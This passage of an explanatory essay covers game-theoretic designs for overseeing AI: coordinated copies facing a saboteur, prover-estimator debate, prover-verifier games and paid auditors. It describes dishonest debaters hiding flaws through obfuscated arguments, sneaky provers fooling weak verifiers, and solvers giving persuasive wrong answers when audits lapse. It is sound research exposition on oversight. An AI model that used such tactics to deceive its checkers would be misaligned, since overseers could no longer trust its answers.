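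Now let one agent own both decisions but randomise separately at each. Whatever the saboteur does, one file has at least a 1/2 chance of containing the bug, and the agent can send both copies there. In equilibrium it must therefore win at least half the time. But the saboteur can respond to $p$ and $q$ by choosing the file that the copies are less likely to check together, which limits them to the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. The product of these two numbers is

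$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{16},$$

so the smaller is at most 1/4. The agent can't win at least half the time and at most a quarter of the time, so there is no equilibrium. The same proof applies if both copies share one rule, with $p = q$.

Two separate players have an equilibrium at 1/4 and a single owner doesn't, because only the owner can move both copies at once. Against a saboteur who picks a file at random, sending both copies to file 1 raises the chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2. The saboteur then switches to file 2, the owner follows, and the cycle continues.

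A shared seed gives the single owner an equilibrium. If the seed sends both copies to file 1 with probability $c$, they win with probability $bc + (1-b)(1-c)$. At $c = 1/2$ they win with probability 1/2 whatever the saboteur does, and a saboteur who also picks at random can keep them from doing better.

| Drawing | Equilibria | Chance that the copies win |
|---|---|---|
| **Two separate players** | Three | 0, 0 or 1/4 |
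| **One agent, separate randomisation** | None | |
| **One agent, shared seed** | One | 1/2 |

The seed has to be secret from the saboteur. If the top copy writes "check file 1" in both prompts, a saboteur who can read them will put the bug in file 2. In a common-interest game, a visible seed does no harm.

### The best a team can guarantee

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams that share a payoff and face one adversary with the opposite payoff. The team can agree on strategies beforehand, but its members have to randomise independently. A team-maxmin equilibrium gives the team the most it can guarantee under these conditions. For the two copies this is

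$$\max_{p,q}\ \min_{b}\ W = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) credits von Stengel and Koller with showing that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team than this one. A designer who can make copies follow an agreed plan can therefore ignore the two equilibria worth 0. A designer who trains the copies may not be able to ignore them, because if both copies always check file 1, their guarantee is 0, and changing either copy alone leaves it at 0.

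Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, measured two kinds of loss, one of which comes from landing in the wrong equilibrium. They proved that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the team-maxmin equilibrium, even with two teammates, two actions each, and payoffs of only 0 or 1. The bug hunt is a game of this size, and its worst equilibrium has a payoff of 0.

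The other is the loss from having no shared seed. With $n$ players, including the adversary, and $m$ actions each, a seed can multiply the team's guarantee by up to $m^{n-2}$. In the bug hunt this limit is 2, which matches the rise from 1/4 to 1/2. If ten copies had to check the same file, they would win half the time with a secret seed and once in 1,024 tries without one. In some games a seed doesn't raise the guarantee at all, so its benefit depends on how closely the copies have to coordinate their actions.

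Computing the team-maxmin equilibrium is hard, and Basilico and colleagues note that even approximating its value is hard. Finding an arbitrary Nash equilibrium is easier. In *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals describe finding an exact one as CLS-complete for a team with one adversary, and there are efficient methods for finding approximate ones. But a method that finds an arbitrary equilibrium might return the one where the copies always check the wrong file.

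### Prover-estimator debate

Two players with opposite payoffs don't have this selection problem. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, a given player's payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium, provided both players can randomise over complete plans. Debate is zero-sum, so its designers don't have to worry that training will pick an equilibrium with the wrong payoff, but an honest debater may still be unable to find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

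In the obfuscated arguments problem, an honest debater knows that a dishonest one has made a false claim but can't tell which claim is false. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that it isn't, but has no practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater then splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater has to guess which to challenge, and a wrong guess makes the dishonest debater look right.

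*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. The prover answers the question and breaks it into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only assigns probabilities to those subclaims.

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover lists subclaims that would settle the current claim.
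3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
4. The system draws a set of answers from that distribution and works out whether the current claim would follow.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's probabilities. The prover's reward in a round with $k$ rounds still to come is

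$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(c_k - \hat{p}_k),$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $\hat{p}_k$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and $c_k$ is 1 if the claim follows from the drawn answers and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's verdict, $a_k$, is $-1$ for too high, 1 for too low and 0 for about right. For example, suppose the estimator gave a claim 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims make the claim true only 60% of the time. A prover who said "too high" expects 0.3, multiplied by the scale for that round. One who said "too low" expects to lose the same amount.

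In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each equally likely, and so give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever range the prover picks probably has no factor, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick, the next error is about 0.01. The prover earns very little because it can't find the flaw either.

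The main theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on the prover's average payoff. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim gets at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator, where $d$ is the depth of the recursion. For any prover, some estimator limits the average payoff to about the same amount multiplied by the prover's rate of correct answers. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, as long as each claim splits into a few subclaims. The computation grows as $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten.

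Brown-Cohen and colleagues then show that if the conditions of the theorem hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first and the other player responds to it. This result is much stronger than anything known about market making, because it covers every such equilibrium. Designers can also tell whether training has worked by looking at the prover's average payoff. In amplification, the model matches its target at both good and bad fixed points, so a match doesn't show whether training has worked.

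The most restrictive condition is stability. A way of splitting a claim is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. One quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. A claim that depends on all of its 100 steps has a $\rho$ of 100, because an error in one random step gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong but always changes the conclusion.

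When an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol may reject a true answer. It still doesn't reward false ones, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and reserving debate for questions with many pieces of uncertain evidence. An early version of their paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

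The training signal can also be weak. With $\rho = 4$ and a depth of 3, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256. The theorem assumes the human's judgments in the last round are correct, so it doesn't rule out false claims that people find convincing. It also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, and the paper has no experiments to test this.

### The order of moves

Which player should commit first depends on what each one wants. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game where a weak verifier tries to give the right answer and a stronger prover tries to make the verifier say yes. For example, if the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign, the prover sends coordinates and the verifier looks at that spot. The two cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

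| Who commits first | Does reaching equilibrium guarantee reliable checking? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier** | Yes, if the question comes later | |
| **Neither** | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| **Prover** | No | The prover sends useless messages |

If neither the prover nor the verifier commits to a strategy first, reliable checking is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a pattern in which the verifier ignores every message. Copies that share a goal have the same bad equilibrium, in which a helper always sends the same word and the top copy ignores it. Making the prover partly adversarial doesn't remove it. A verifier that commits first can avoid it by adopting a sound way of checking, because the prover will then respond with messages that pass the check.

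A prover that commits first has a reason to be uninformative. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. Suppose half the right answers are yes. If the messages are useless, the verifier says 50% every time and the prover's loss is 0.69. If they let the verifier be 90% sure of the right answer, the average loss is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{2} \approx 1.20.$$

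The prover therefore does better by telling the verifier nothing. In prover-estimator debate, the prover can lead because an honest prover can earn more than a dishonest one. There is also a technical reason. The proof builds the estimator to fit a particular prover, so the prover has to come first.

A third problem arises if the verifier sees the question before it chooses its strategy. It can then choose "always say yes" or "always say no" for that question, and learn nothing about checking.

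*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) uses language models in a game with a verifier, a helpful prover and a sneaky prover. It proves that the verifier and helpful prover have a complete and sound way of checking solutions if and only if they belong to an equilibrium in which the verifier leads. Complete means that the helpful prover can convince the verifier of correct solutions, and sound means that no prover can convince it of incorrect ones.

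The experiments by Anil and colleagues are some of the better evidence for using an adversary. On two algorithmic tasks, verifiers trained against a prover that always argued that the answer was yes learned to check its messages. The checks still worked when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised messages directly to fool it. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. A top copy that has only worked with honest helpers may have the same weakness.

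Changing the order of moves can't remove the bad equilibria in every game. In the one-coin version of market making, M's forecast is about 0.75 whether M commits first, Adv commits first, or neither does.

### Paying an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of choosing rewards that lead to a good equilibrium. It starts from the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. In the paper's setup, a solver answers questions and can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer. An auditor decides whether to spend resources on a closer check.

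This game normally has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. If the solver is always honest, auditing only costs money, so the auditor stops. The solver then starts to cheat, the auditor resumes auditing, and the solver becomes honest again. An adversary rewarded only for finding errors therefore loses its reason to look once the solver has become honest.

There is one equilibrium in which both randomise. Let $\Omega$ be the solver's gain from cheating and $F$ the difference in its reward between passing an audit and failing one. The auditor earns $c$ for catching a bad answer, pays $k$ for every audit and loses a further $f$ for a false alarm. The equilibrium probabilities are

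$$P(\text{honest}) = \frac{c-k}{c+f}, \qquad P(\text{audit}) = \frac{\Omega}{F}.$$

With $\Omega = 0.3$, $F = 1.5$, $c = 1$, $k = 0.1$ and $f = 0.2$, the solver is honest 75% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the penalty to $F = 3$ halves the auditing rate but leaves honesty at 75%. Increasing the auditor's reward for a catch to 10 raises honesty to 97%. The solver's honesty in equilibrium depends on the auditor's rewards, and a designer who thought only about punishing the solver could easily miss this.

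Training doesn't generally settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards as training proceeds. A controller tries one of eight sets of rewards, lets both models adapt, measures the results on separate problems, and chooses again. They tested this on programming problems, where the solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug. Each role used a 7-billion-parameter model.

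| Training method | Wrong solutions submitted, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| **Changing rewards** | 28.6% |
| **Fixed rewards, detailed** | 59.8% |
| **Fixed rewards, right or wrong** | 60.8% |
| **Solver alone** | 62.2% |

The rate had started at 61.9%, so only the changing rewards made much difference. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver submitted wrong code 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the model with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. But it also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, and the results are stronger evidence that the choice of rewards can matter a great deal than that the system found a better equilibrium.

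Agarwal and colleagues also consider using several auditors, with a closer check only when a minimum number of them object. They warn that auditors may free-ride or copy one another's false alarms. If the threshold is two, the auditors have a coordination problem of their own. When the others stay silent, a single objection doesn't trigger the closer check, so no auditor gains by objecting alone, and a wrong answer can pass even though every auditor has noticed the mistake.
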